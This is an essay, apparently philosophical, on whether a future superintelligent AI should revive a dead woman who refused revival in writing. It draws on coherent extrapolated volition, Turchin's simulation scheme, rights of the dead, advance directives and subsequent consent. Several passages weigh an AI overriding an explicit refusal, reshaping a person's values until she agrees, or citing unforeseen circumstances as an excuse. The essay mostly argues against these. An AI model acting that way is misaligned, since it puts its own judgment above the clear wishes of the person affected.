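It is also hard to say what full information would involve. A list of facts about 2240 wouldn't tell her what it is like to live there. The surest way to learn that is to live there, but by then the adviser would have friends in 2240 and would want to keep them. The order in which she learns things could matter too. She might take the news that her home town was under water calmly if the AI had first told her that medicine had cured heart disease, but she might stop listening if it began with the town.

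One suggestion is to model many versions of the imagined woman who signed up for cryonics at fifty and cancelled at eighty, and let them vote on whether to revive her. The versions would start from different ages and learn things in different orders. If most of them start from age fifty, revival will probably win, so whoever chooses the versions may be choosing the result. Modelling her in that much detail might also amount to reviving her before anyone knows whether she would object.

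Yudkowsky gives three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable the answer is. "Muddle" is how much the person contradicts herself, as when she would complain whether or not she got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the answer to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. If the letter gives the bookkeeper's only reasons, correcting them involves a short distance and little spread, and the problems with ideal advisers hardly arise.

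### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky designed these measures for a much larger purpose, deciding what a superintelligent AI should do. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly that the AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

1. The AI models the minds of the people now alive, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.
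3. It works out a range of possible answers, since people's futures depend partly on chance.
4. It looks for wishes that these improved people share, and gives more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak or confused ones.
5. It acts on the shared wishes and leaves other questions open.
6. If the improved people would want a different procedure, it replaces this one.

Step 4 takes into account how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and should "listen carefully for 'no'". Such rules could help people who refused revival, but he adds in the same paper that they may belong to whatever humanity builds later rather than to the starting procedure.

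The AI is extrapolating the wishes of a population, and an objector is only one person. Yudkowsky considers giving each person's extrapolated wishes control over that person's life. He rejects this as a starting point because a collective procedure can later hand decisions back to individuals, but an individual procedure could never become collective. He accepts that a majority might then override what a minority regards as an inalienable right.

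The 2004 paper's proposal gives the dead no share of the decision, since it considers the wishes of "those billions now in existence". The paper also discusses whether the past should have a veto over the future. Its example is that some Americans of 1800, if they saw the America of 2000, would be horrified to find that slavery had ended.

Arbital explicitly leaves out the dead, unless a large majority of the living, once extrapolated, would want to include them. The main reason is practical. "Everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people can agree on without a fight, and nobody outside it can complain. In the page's words, the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". This is a poor reason when the AI is deciding whether to revive the dead, because anyone it revived could complain.

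Arbital counts cryonics patients whom the AI could retrieve among the people whose wishes it should consult, partly because they will be present in the future and partly because their relatives might take offence. The bookkeeper's brain is in storage and the AI could retrieve her, so perhaps she counts. But she will be present in the future only if the AI revives her, so whether it should consult her wishes would depend on whether it was going to override them. The AI could avoid this circularity by counting everyone it can revive, but if it can rebuild people from records, that might include nearly everyone who ever lived.

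A comment on the page points out that someone old-fashioned could propose giving equal weight to every human who has ever lived. On one estimate, about 100 billion humans have lived and roughly 7 per cent of them are alive now, so the dead would have about thirteen times the weight of the living.

### Honouring what people actually wanted

In *What we owe the past*, Chen (2022) quotes that estimate while arguing that we have obligations to past people as well as future ones, though he doesn't propose giving the dead a majority. He imagines a conservationist who dies and leaves a trust fund to save rainforests. In 2100 her grandchildren laugh at the will and spend the money on exterminating 99.99 per cent of the world's species and filling the planet with puppies, kittens, axolotls and three other cute animals. Chen thinks the living should at least honour what the dead valued when doing so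 requires little sacrifice, for example by upholding their wills.

Chen applies the same idea to himself. At seventeen he was confirmed as a Catholic, which committed him to attending mass every Sunday for life. At twenty-seven his relationship with the Church was more complicated, but he still went about 95 to 98 per cent of the time, partly because he wanted his thirty-seven-year-old self to take his current commitments seriously. He calls ignoring his younger self's values "a kind of murder", although he thinks the obligation is limited and that an hour a week is a reasonable amount of time to give. A reader of his draft described this as a bargain between the stages of a life, in which a person honours earlier commitments up to a point and can expect their later self to do the same.

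Several commenters disagreed. One said that the dead feel nothing, and that many of our ancestors would have hated racial equality and tolerance of homosexuality, so we are probably right to disappoint them. Another doubted that honouring the dead is the best way to get future people to honour us, since we could write persuasive arguments for our values instead. A third compared a dead person to a friend who won't change his mind whatever the evidence, and whose opinions we gradually stop trusting.

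The point about prejudiced ancestors is good, but it mostly concerns wishes about how other people live. The bookkeeper's wish was about her own brain and life, and the AI can honour it by leaving her brain in the freezer. The comparison with the stubborn friend seems unfair to her, because he ignored evidence he had heard, while she died before there was any. Her lack of evidence is a reason to doubt her predictions about 2240, but it doesn't make her values less trustworthy.

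A commenter called Jay took a middle position, treating a younger self's opinions only as evidence but making an exception for pledges. At forty, Jay would break a pledge made at thirty only if the thirty-year-old would not have made it knowing what the forty-year-old knows. No longer wanting to keep the pledge would not be enough. This test combines the older person's knowledge with the younger person's values, which is close to what the AI needs to do with the letter.

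### Turchin's proposals for objectors

Turchin expects getting permission to be harder than the engineering, as it is for anyone who wants to build in a historic city. The simulation scheme includes three proposals for people who would object.

For extreme cases, Turchin would split the objector into parts and switch off those that don't want to live, so that every part gets what it wants. But this makes sense only if the parts are separate subjects. A woman may know she would enjoy more life and still think that hers should end at eighty-four. She has made one decision, in which she already considered her wish to live. If the AI keeps the wish and deletes the decision, it overrules her.

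The method would also justify reviving almost anyone, since nearly everyone has some desire to go on living. An AI could also use it to justify not reviving someone who had begged for revival, by finding the part of her that was tired of living and keeping only that. The method gives no basis for choosing which part to keep.

Yudkowsky's rule is that when a person's wishes conflict, an AI should side with the ones the person endorses. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. An AI that wanted to help Fred would discount the hatred, because Fred himself would. By this rule, the AI should follow a settled objector's refusal to be revived, because the objector endorses that refusal.

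Turchin's mindless stand-ins are meant for people who don't want to be simulated, but as we saw, it would be hard to make one of someone's wife of fifty years. Yudkowsky notes a similar difficulty with his own procedure, because a ban on conscious models might limit how accurately an AI can predict individuals. Still, the stand-ins are at least an attempt to do what the objector asked.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Turchin goes further and treats the wish for resurrection as one setting in the AI's model of a mind. The AI would not bring to life any model in which the setting is "false". This is hard to reconcile with splitting objectors, because under this rule they would never wake up.

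When people left no record of their wishes, the rule also leads the AI to choose versions of them that welcome revival. Suppose the surviving traces of a Bronze Age farmer fit a hundred possible minds, seventy of which would refuse revival. The AI discards those seventy and revives one of the other thirty. The revived farmer will be glad to be alive, whatever the real farmer would have wanted.

The remaining proposal relies on Turchin's claim that refusing revival out of fear of a hostile AI is self-defeating. Suppose that across the multiverse, a thousand kind AIs and one cruel one would each revive the bookkeeper once. If she permits revival, the cruel AI revives one of her 1,001 copies. If she refuses, the kind AIs obey her, and only the cruel one revives her. Turchin concludes that the AI shouldn't take such a refusal literally, and should ask what she would want if she knew these odds.

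The odds are the same whatever a woman's reasons for refusing, but the argument gives her a reason to consent only if she wants to improve her chances of waking up in kind hands. If she objects to being revived at all, perhaps on religious grounds, the odds give her no reason to change her mind, because consenting would mean 1,001 revivals instead of one.

A refusal made out of fear may still deserve to be followed. Turchin assumes that every AI is either kind and able to give the revived person a good life, or cruel and certain to ignore her wishes. Many objectors might be more afraid of an AI that means well and follows instructions but makes a mess of their lives. Refusing does protect them from that kind of AI, since it follows instructions. An AI that is about to discount a refusal should consider whether it is of that kind, and it may be a poor judge of this.

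Turchin also suggests that kind AIs could rescue a tortured mind by making so many copies of it that almost all of them are run by kind AIs. If they would do this even for someone who had refused revival, her refusal would no longer mean that only the cruel AI would revive her, so there would be less reason to discount it.

### Repairing the will to live

RomanS would treat many objectors as patients. *Resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem* says it makes no sense to resurrect people who don't want to live unless someone also repairs their will to live. The LessWrong version suggests bringing back the people they loved, treating physical causes such as gut bacteria that bring on suicidal thoughts, and giving them thorough psychiatric care. RomanS admits that none of this will help in some cases and leaves open what to do then.

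In the discussion below the essay, RomanS made the much stronger claim that only people with a severe mental illness choose to die, however tragic their circumstances. RomanS expects future psychiatry to cure nearly all of them.

Illness certainly explains why some people want to die. The BMJ (2008) published a post about a depressed London woman in her thirties who decided she wanted to die, described in the title as the "I'm lucky to be alive" patient. If she had died and left a note refusing revival, the note would have been poor evidence of what she wanted when she was well. But we can learn little from one recovery about how often illness explains such a wish.

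Some people with no obvious sign of illness also defend choosing one's own death. In *Euthanasia and Afterlife Beliefs*, two Australian men, aged 77 and 62, said that people have the right to choose when they die, whether or not doctors approve. This is weak evidence against RomanS, because someone can believe in a right without wanting to use it. Better evidence may come from the ancient Stoics, who considered suicide an honourable way out of unbearable pain. RomanS could reply that any Stoic who acted on this was ill, but if the only symptom is the wish to die, the claim has become true by definition. RomanS is also inconsistent, allowing that a resurrected Aleister Crowley, free of mental illness and aware of what he was losing, might choose to die again.

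Even if RomanS were right about everyone who chooses to die, that wouldn't show that the bookkeeper was ill, because she didn't choose to die. She died at eighty-four, having asked people not to revive her. Similarly, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion may want very much to live, but not by that means.

The LessWrong commenter mentioned earlier, jbash, called this kind of repair either mind control or the making of a different person. To jbash, resurrecting someone changed only so that she wants to live looked much like resurrecting someone changed only so that she wants to have sex with you, or loves the dictator.

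RomanS replied by adding to the essay that the repair needs the person's consent, and asked jbash to imagine a friend with severe depression whom a drug could cure completely, with no side effects. RomanS argued that offering the drug would surely be all right and that nobody would call the friend's recovery mind control. RomanS also pointed out that paramedics try to save people who have attempted suicide.

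RomanS is right about the friend, but the friend is alive and can agree to a repair. A dead person who refused revival can't agree before she wakes, and if the AI wakes her to ask, it has already done what she refused.

The two examples also differ in what counts as success. A doctor who treats depression wants the patient to sleep, think clearly and enjoy things again. The treatment has worked if she recovers, even if she still doesn't want another century of life. But an AI that is repairing her will to live hasn't finished until she agrees, which makes it much more like jbash's dictator, who will go on adjusting people until they love him.

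### Correcting a belief or replacing a value

An objector might end up wanting to live either because the AI corrected her mistakes or because it changed what she cares about. Her agreement alone doesn't show which happened, so a better test is what the AI had to change to get it. The AI should work out what she was trying to avoid or protect by refusing. It should then correct only her factual mistakes, as in Jay's question, and ask whether she would still refuse if she cared about the same things. If she wouldn't, her refusal rested on a false belief. If the AI can get her agreement only by changing what she cares about, it is replacing a value.

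The correction should also be one she would readily have accepted, which Yudkowsky would call a short distance. The AI should apply the same test to people who asked for revival. If it finds mistakes behind many refusals but never behind a request, it is probably looking for excuses to revive people.

If the bookkeeper's letter gives all her reasons, her refusal fails the test. She refused because she expected pain and loneliness, and she was wrong to expect them. But people rarely write down every reason, and she may have left out the one that mattered most to her.

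Religious refusals are harder because they involve beliefs and values that are difficult to separate. An online commenter on the preferences of the dead describes two men who ask for burial at sea. One loves the sea, and the other thinks Poseidon will resurrect his soul only if he is buried there. The commenter would honour the first wish and ignore the second, because it depends on a false belief.

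Suppose a devout woman refuses revival and writes that her church forbids it, but the church has never ruled on revival. After her death, its leaders decide that it is a medical treatment like any other. She wanted to obey her church and was mistaken about what it taught. The AI can correct that mistake without changing her faith, and she would probably then agree to revival at once. Some believers would welcome the technology. Turchin presented the simulation scheme to the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2019, at a conference whose theme was "Redeeming Our Dead".

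Now suppose she refuses because she wants only God to raise her. She has built her life on her trust in God, and it shapes whom she loves and what she hopes for. An AI that is sure there is no God might still treat her like the man who believed in Poseidon, but it can't take away her belief and leave everything else she cared about as it was. Arbital counts it as unhelpful to give vegetarians pepperoni pizza on the grounds that it would taste best to them. Reviving this woman because she would enjoy it seems unhelpful in the same way.

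Turchin's tailored afterlife would change her mind slowly, in a process that the paper compares to going back to school. That is at least a medium distance, and she would have to be revived before the process could begin. If she then lost her faith, she might be glad of another century or see no point in one. With this much spread, the AI can't claim to know what she would have wanted, so it should read her refusal as she wrote it.

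## Does a refusal made in life bind those who come later?

Even if the AI concludes that the bookkeeper would be better off alive and would have agreed to revival if she had known more, it might still have no right to revive her, because she told everyone not to.

Consent releases people from duties. If you own a garden, you have a claim that other people stay out, and they have a duty to do so. When you invite a friend in, you waive that claim against them. Doing you a favour doesn't waive it. A stranger who climbs the fence at night and prunes your roses well has still trespassed, even if you never find out. *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins* (Bowen, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a friend promises to meet you at a bar but doesn't turn up, so you go home sober and get a lot of work done the next day. You benefited from the broken promise, but your friend still owed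 it to you to come.

If the bookkeeper still has a claim over her brain and life, the AI would wrong her by reviving her without her consent, however much she enjoyed it. But some philosophers deny that the dead have claims against anyone.

### Can the dead have rights?

The answer depends partly on what rights are for. Will theorists think rights protect choices. On their view, a person with a right has some control over another person's duty, such as the power to insist on it or waive it. The dead can do neither, so on this view they have no rights. Smolensky points out in *Rights of the Dead*, a 2009 article on American law, that this reasoning also excludes living people who are comatose or senile. A will theorist can support laws that protect such people or enforce wills, but has to explain those laws without saying that the comatose or the dead have rights.

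The will theory has a similar problem with a patient under anaesthetic, who can't insist on anything either. A will theorist would presumably reply that the patient chose beforehand and will be able to choose again when she wakes. But if the AI revives the bookkeeper, the same will be true of her. De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, holds that the dead can't have rights or make claims "either now or in the future", and revival would make the part about the future false. Biostasis' *Cryonics, Death, Society* places cryonics patients somewhere between life and irreversible death.

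On the will theory, oddly, whether the bookkeeper had a right not to be revived depends on whether the AI revives her. If it leaves her dead, she never regains control over anything, so she had no right for it to violate. If it revives her, her loss of control was temporary, more like that of the patient under anaesthetic, and the AI has overridden her refusal. The view is consistent, and an AI that wanted to be sure of violating nobody's rights would leave her brain frozen.

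Interest theorists think that rights protect interests, whether or not the person can still make choices. Smolensky uses this theory to explain why American courts usually uphold wills, burial instructions and decisions about organ donation, even when the living want something else. On this account, the law can protect a dead person's interest only if there is a record of it, in a document or in someone's memory. The bookkeeper's form is such a record. In *The Constitution After Death*, Smith (2020) argues that the dead can even hold constitutional rights, and cites a long common-law tradition of protecting their dignity and their wills.

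Whether a dead person has any interests to protect depends on the theory of welfare. But if revival would be good for the bookkeeper overall, her interests seem to favour it, and it's hard to see how they could also give her a right against it.

Bowen discusses two ideas that might help. According to Victor Tadros, people have an interest in others not interfering with them for their own good, even though this may make their lives go better. If so, the bookkeeper could have a right against a revival that benefits her. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer instead asks whether a duty protects something that is typically good for the kind of being it protects. Control over one's own body is typically good for human beings, so the bookkeeper could have a right to it even if she would have done better without it. Bowen finds it unclear why a duty that benefits people like her should be owed to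 her in particular. Tadros's idea avoids this difficulty because the interest is her own.

Even if the dead have rights, those rights may not last two centuries. Smolensky lists four things that limit them: whether the right is still possible to exercise, how important it is, how long the person has been dead, and whether it conflicts with the interests of the living. A dead woman can't vote, but anyone can respect a refusal of revival by doing nothing. Control over one's body is also an important right, and leaving the bookkeeper dead does very little harm to the living.

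Time is a bigger difficulty. In 2009 some American states limited how long a dead person kept the right to control the commercial use of their identity, mostly to between forty and a hundred years. Smolensky argues that a dead person's interests can never grow, because the dead can't reorder their preferences, and that those interests shrink as the people who knew the person die. Kramer also ties the rights of the dead to their continuing presence in other people's lives. Bowen objects that Shakespeare would then keep his rights far longer than an ordinary philosopher, and that someone who died without friends or family would have none.

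The argument from time may be right about reputation, which exists only in other people's minds, but it is much less convincing about revival. By 2240 nobody may remember the bookkeeper or care about her form, but she is the one who would wake up, and being revived would matter as much to her as if she had died the week before.

### Wronging without harming

Someone who thinks that the dead have no interests can still object to ignoring what they asked for when that breaks a promise to them. The philosopher Ernest Partridge gives the example of Alfred Nobel's will. If Nobel's family had overturned it and spent the money on hospitals, they would not have harmed him, since nothing could change his life by then. But they would have broken an agreement with him and made it harder for others to trust that their own wills would be carried out.

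Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, finds such explanations too indirect. If the dead have no interests, we should tell people so, and they should stop trying to control what happens after they die. The explanations also work only where people have expectations to disappoint. Dees's example is taking sperm from a dead man, which hardly anyone thinks about in advance.

The bookkeeper did have expectations, because the bank took her brain on the terms she wrote on its form. If banks ignored such terms, fewer people would donate, so Partridge's account protects her fairly well, at least while there are potential donors to deter. But suppose that by 2240 nobody needs to donate a brain or make a will, because nobody dies. Reviving her then wouldn't damage anyone's trust, but she would seem to have the same complaint.

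Bowen distinguishes duties owed to someone from duties merely about them. A duty not to hurt a dog, for example, might be owed to its owner. A duty to leave the bookkeeper's brain alone might likewise be owed to the bank or to future donors, and it would then disappear along with them. If the duty is owed to her, breaking it wrongs her, and someone may fittingly resent that wrong. Bowen adds that the dead can't resent anything, so the living have to do it on their behalf. Once revived, however, the bookkeeper could resent the wrong herself.

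### Presumed, proxy and hypothetical consent

An actual refusal is the person's own act, while presumed, proxy and hypothetical consent all rely on someone else's decision or guess. Each of these justifies less than actual consent would.

Some organ-donation systems presume consent, so everyone who hasn't objected counts as a donor. Dees thinks that supporters of this rule need a compelling argument that it adequately protects people's interests in their own bodies. Even with that argument, the rule can't justify taking organs from someone who did object, because letting people object is what makes the rule acceptable.

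Proxy consent comes from someone the person has authorised to decide for her. Smolensky imagines a man who leaves instructions about his politics and names a like-minded Republican to go on voting for him after his death. A good proxy can respond to events the dead man never foresaw, but has only the authority he gave. In *Hecht v. Superior Court*, a California case, a man had left his frozen sperm to a woman so that she could have his child. The court said she could use it or not, but could not sell it or give it away. Likewise, the bookkeeper's husband, revived and lonely, couldn't consent to her revival unless she had left that decision to him.

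Hypothetical consent is a prediction of what someone would have agreed to if asked. It is the usual justification for operating on an unconscious stranger after a car crash. The surgeon can't get permission in time, so she acts on the best available evidence of what the stranger would say, which is that most people want to live.

Predicting that someone would consent doesn't justify overriding a refusal they have already given. Suppose you ask to borrow your neighbour's car and she says no. Even if you are sure she would have said yes had she known how carefully you drive, you may try to persuade her, but you may not take the car. The surgeon relied on a prediction only because the stranger couldn't answer, and your neighbour has already answered.

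Unlike you, the AI can't try persuasion first, which makes the bookkeeper's refusal more frustrating but doesn't turn a prediction into permission. A prediction can still help the AI work out what she was refusing. If your neighbour's note had said "Don't take the car, the brakes are broken", and a garage had since repaired them, you could reasonably wonder whether the note still applied.

### Comparisons with medicine and reproduction

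There is little law on revival itself. In England and Wales people may arrange to be frozen after death, but *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* describes "somewhat of a legal vacuum" about the disputes that could follow. The nearest guidance comes from cases in which someone refused something while they could, and others later had to decide what to do.

The closest case in the bookkeeper's favour is *Malette v. Shulman*. A doctor in Ontario gave a transfusion to an unconscious woman after a road accident, although she carried a card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. He probably saved her life. She sued him for battery and won 20,000 Canadian dollars, and in 1990 the province's Court of Appeal upheld the award. The doctor had argued that nobody had explained to her the risks of refusing, but the judges held that her right to refuse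 didn't depend on her understanding those risks.

Malette's doctor had a stronger reason to act than the AI does, because he would otherwise have been letting a living patient die, and the bookkeeper is already dead. But Malette could have torn up her card at any time before the accident. The bookkeeper has had no chance to change her mind in the two hundred years her form has been on file, so it is weaker evidence of what she would say in 2240, although it is still the only answer she gave.

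An order against resuscitation does not by itself show that a patient would refuse revival, though it looks even more like such a refusal, since staff following a valid order do not try to restart the patient's heart. Dees regards the right to refuse treatment, even when refusing means death, as the minimum that people need to control how their lives end. But many of these orders reflect poor odds of a good recovery. Resuscitating a frail woman of eighty-four often fails, and may break her ribs or damage her brain. She might have wanted it very much if it would have left her healthy. An AI that found only such an order would know that she refused one unpleasant procedure, so it should treat her like the dead who left no view on revival.

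The paramedics in RomanS's argument, who try to save people after suicide attempts, rely on an emergency rule. It lets them treat a patient who can't make decisions, provided that delay would be dangerous and they know of no valid refusal. In a few minutes they can't tell whether someone made a settled choice or was ill, drunk or frightened. Dees suggests waiting periods and checks for depression and coercion when people ask for help to die, but a paramedic has no time for either.

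A paramedic's patient dies if he waits, but an AI with a preserved brain can wait another year without harming the bookkeeper, as long as the freezer works. A patient whom the paramedic treats wrongly can refuse treatment later, whereas the bookkeeper's revival could be undone only if she died again. Thau (2020) argues that even compulsory cryonics could enhance people's autonomy. Perhaps it could, if storing people keeps their options open, but this would be a reason to store the bookkeeper's brain, not yet to wake her.

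In Dees's organ-donation case, Antonio has told his family all his life that he wants his body buried intact. When he dies, his wife Claire tells the doctors to take his organs anyway. According to Smolensky, American law generally upholds a person's own decision about donation over the family's. The philosopher John Harris thinks that nobody is entitled to keep his corpse whole when its organs could save other people's lives. Dees answers that an intact body is central to some people's religion or sense of themselves, and that even vaccination laws, which protect whole populations, usually allow religious exceptions.

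Harris's argument relies on a patient who will die without the organ, but no one will die if the bookkeeper isn't revived. Taking Antonio's kidneys does nothing for him, while revival might benefit the bookkeeper greatly. Reviving her is therefore less like using a corpse and more like treating a patient by force for her own good, and doctors need a patient's consent even when the treatment would benefit her.

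In the last case, Tyrone dies in a car accident at twenty-seven. He was never keen on having children, but his mother, Carla, wants a grandchild and orders the doctors to retrieve his sperm. Courts have been strict about consent to posthumous fatherhood. In *Woodward v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2002), a Massachusetts court had to decide whether children conceived after their father's death were his heirs. It said that silence, or ambiguous signs that a man wanted to father children after his death, should not count as consent. The father must have clearly agreed both to the conception and to supporting the child.

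Smolensky's example shows how demanding the standard for consent is. A man stores his sperm before radiation treatment and dies, and the sperm bank loses the document that recorded his wishes. His widow wants to have his child, but his children from an earlier marriage object. Smolensky expects her to lose, even though he must have had some reason to store his sperm. By the same standard, donating a brain to a research bank would not be consent to revival, even if the donor had written nothing on the form.

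Carla might say that fatherhood is good for Tyrone whether he wanted it or not. Dees compares this to the films in which a selfish young man has to look after children and finds that his life has more meaning. This sometimes happens to the living, but Tyrone will never get to know his child, so he can't discover he was wrong. The bookkeeper could discover she was wrong about being alive in 2240, and this is the main difference between her case and his.

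But the difference disappears if the woman who wakes is a replica, because the bookkeeper, like Tyrone, could then never learn to appreciate the result. Posthumous reproduction would in that case be a very close comparison, and a rule as strict as the one in *Woodward* would also forbid making replicas of people who died without saying whether they wanted to be replicated.

### Can an earlier self bind a later one?

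Dees describes a man called Marvin who writes a directive for his own dementia. If he ever stops recognising his family, doctors are to keep him comfortable but not prolong his life, even by treating an easily cured pneumonia. When he catches pneumonia years later, he no longer recognises his family and has forgotten the directive, but he seems perfectly happy watching soap operas and game shows.

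The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would say the doctors should follow the directive. Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that Dworkin separates our interest in pleasant experiences from our "critical interests", which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Dworkin thinks that when someone can no longer form a view about their whole life, others should rely on the person's earlier view.

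Rebecca Dresser, another legal scholar, disagrees. She argues that a patient's interests depend on what he can still experience and care about. She calls it "nonsense" to claim that things like privacy and dignity affect the well-being of many patients whose minds are severely impaired. On this view, the doctors should treat Marvin's pneumonia because he enjoys his life, and the shame he would once have felt about it no longer matters.

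Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that old values can matter, but only once the patient has lost the ability to value or care about anything. Marvin may still care about many things. Franklin-Hall thinks old and new values can both count, and that an old value continues to count until the person gives it up while still able to understand it. One of Franklin-Hall's examples is Ms Bell, who has dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she used to want kept in the family. If she can no longer grasp why they mattered to her, she hasn't changed her mind about them. Her old wish still counts for something, and so does her pleasure in giving them away.

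Unlike Marvin, the bookkeeper, once awake, could read her form, remember why she wrote it and decide that she had been wrong. All four of these philosophers, including Dworkin, would then give authority to her present view. So if she had written "and if anyone does revive me, kill me at once", nobody should obey that instruction against her will.

Until she is revived, a woman who refused revival has no present view that could conflict with her refusal. On Dworkin's or Franklin-Hall's approach, the refusal therefore stands as her final decision. Dresser's approach would give it no weight, because a dead woman can't care about anything, but for the same reason she would have no present interest in being revived.

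Marvin's case is hard because a contented man already exists and will probably die if the doctors follow his directive. No such person exists while the bookkeeper's brain is in storage. The AI would have to create the later self whose wishes are supposed to outweigh the earlier one's. Whether her approval could excuse the AI afterwards is a separate question, but the AI can't rely on that approval before she has given it.

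Franklin-Hall writes about what is good for patients and deliberately leaves out their authority over their own lives. Considering that authority would presumably give the bookkeeper's refusal more weight. Some philosophers also think that very severe dementia leaves a different person behind, in which case a directive would be one person's instruction about how to treat someone else. This seems doubtful for Marvin, but a replica would be a different person, so the bookkeeper's form would have no authority over her replica once it was awake.

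### Choices she could not have imagined

William Marsh Rice left money for an institute in Houston that would teach the white inhabitants of the city and the state free of charge. The trustees of what became Rice University later admitted students of other races and began charging fees. Dees thinks they were right, because Rice's broader aim was a first-rate place of learning and they could no longer achieve it on his exact terms.

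An AI might treat the bookkeeper's form the same way. It could argue from her letter that her broader aim was to avoid pain and loneliness, and that it can now revive her without either. But leaving her dead achieves that aim just as well. So unlike Rice's trustees, the AI doesn't have to depart from the instructions to achieve the aim behind them.

American laws on pregnancy show how easily people can misuse the argument that someone would have chosen differently had they foreseen the circumstances. Several states set aside a woman's advance refusal of life support if she is pregnant. The rationale, Smolensky reports, is that she didn't foresee the pregnancy and would have wanted doctors to keep her alive if she had. Yet in cases about the use of a dead man's sperm, judges refuse to guess what he would have wanted. Smolensky suspects that lawmakers limit the woman's choice because they dislike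 its result, and mentions sexism as another possible explanation. An AI whose goal was to revive people could cite unforeseen circumstances in every case, since a person refusing revival in 2040 could foresee little about 2240.

The rule in England and Wales is more careful. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that the person didn't anticipate the present circumstances and that they would have affected her decision if she had. Whether the second condition is met usually depends on why the person refused. Suppose a man in 1840 swore that no surgeon would ever cut him open, because he had watched his brother scream through an amputation. Ten years later he is unconscious and needs an operation, and surgeons now have ether. He didn't anticipate ether, and it prevents the pain he feared, so his oath probably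 doesn't cover this operation. If he had refused because he thought God forbade surgery, ether would make no difference.

The bookkeeper anticipated revival, since she wrote that nobody was ever to use her brain to bring her back, but she didn't anticipate a healthy body and a neighbourhood of people from her own century. Her letter gives the AI reasonable grounds for thinking that these would have changed her mind. Without it, the AI would only be guessing, and her refusal should stand.

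But if her refusal lapses, she still hasn't consented. She is in the same position as someone who never answered, and the AI needs some reason to think she would have said yes. The letter shows what the bookkeeper was afraid of, but not that she would have wanted another life without those fears. Someone who turns down a picnic because of the forecast may not want to go even if the sun comes out. Since her brain won't deteriorate, the AI has time to look for better evidence, such as a diary in which she regrets that she won't live to see the next century.

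## Can the revived person settle the matter by being asked afterwards?

The AI may never find such a diary. A quicker way to learn what the bookkeeper wants is to revive her and ask. On this proposal, the AI revives everyone it can, including those who objected. It tells each person where they are and what has changed, gives them time to look around, perhaps a month, and then lets them choose between staying alive and a painless second death.

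The best argument for the proposal compares two mistakes. If the AI revives the bookkeeper and she hates it, she can say so, and the mistake lasts a month. If the AI leaves her dead and she would have loved the twenty-third century, she can't tell anyone. The AI could still revive her in 2340 as long as the freezer works, but only if somebody happens to reconsider her case.

Suppose a welcome revival is worth 40 points to her, while an unwelcome month and a second death are worth minus 5. Revival then benefits her on average if the chance that she would welcome it is greater than one in nine. An AI could easily think the chance was higher than that, even knowing she had refused.

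*Cryonics for all?* (Thau 2020) asks whether governments should support, encourage or even require cryonics. Thau argues formally from a general principle of beneficence for policies that promote it, such as subsidies and tax credits. Thau also considers the objection that some of these policies would violate people's autonomy, and argues that autonomy counts in their favour. Objections about cost and population are not fatal either, in Thau's view. The last objection, which Thau considers the most serious, is that whoever revives the preserved might make them suffer.

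One reason to store a woman's brain is to keep her options open. But she can't use those options while she is frozen, so someone who wants her to have the choice also has a reason to wake her.

But the bookkeeper has already chosen not to be revived. Some casinos keep a list of gamblers who have asked not to be let in. A doorman who admitted one of them because the gambler could always leave would be giving him an extra option but ignoring his decision.

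### Is approval afterwards a kind of consent?

Even if revival is a good bet for the bookkeeper, the AI still needs her permission, so her answer afterwards can settle the matter only if it counts as consent. Philosophers call approval given after an act "subsequent consent". The idea goes back to a remark by Gerald Dworkin about parents, who restrict a child expecting the child to see later that they were right. Rosemary Carter developed it in 1977, and most philosophers came to think her critics had refuted it. Chwang (2009) tries to rescue it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*.

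One objection is that consent given afterwards comes too late. Either the AI had a right to wake the bookkeeper or it didn't, and it's hard to see how anything she says a month later could change that. Chwang replies that consent is essentially a matter of not minding. Someone who consents gives up her claim to complain or to demand compensation, and she can do this before or after the event.

Being glad of an act's outcome is different from not minding the act. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad of the outcome and still want him to pay for the bag. In an example from Donald VanDeVeer, a critic of subsequent consent, a gang knocks you out, so you miss a plane that later explodes. You may be extremely grateful to have missed it without consenting to what the gang did.

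The AI was therefore planning to ask the wrong question. "Do you want to stay?" is about the rest of the bookkeeper's life, whereas consent depends on whether she minds having been woken. She could want to stay and still mind. Malette, the Jehovah's Witness, probably owed her life to the transfusion, but she still sued the doctor. Someone else might choose to die again but not mind having been woken to be asked. If the AI treats everyone who stays as having consented, it will include some people who haven't.

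Even if the revived person sincerely says they don't mind, that may not settle the matter. In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) doubts that later approval can make an earlier act consensual, and discusses a real case from a viral video. A woman, Jessica, was about to swing into a canyon on a rope. Earlier that day she had told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't jump. On the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad he had. Sun thinks he still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent before he pushed her.

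Clayton had a better excuse than the AI would have, because Jessica had given him permission that morning, while the bookkeeper has only ever refused. Chwang could reply that if Jessica really doesn't mind the push, she has no complaint left. That may be true, but it sounds more like forgiveness than permission, and Chwang tentatively suggests calling it forgiveness. If so, the AI shouldn't plan on receiving it, because expecting to be forgiven for something doesn't entitle anyone to do it.

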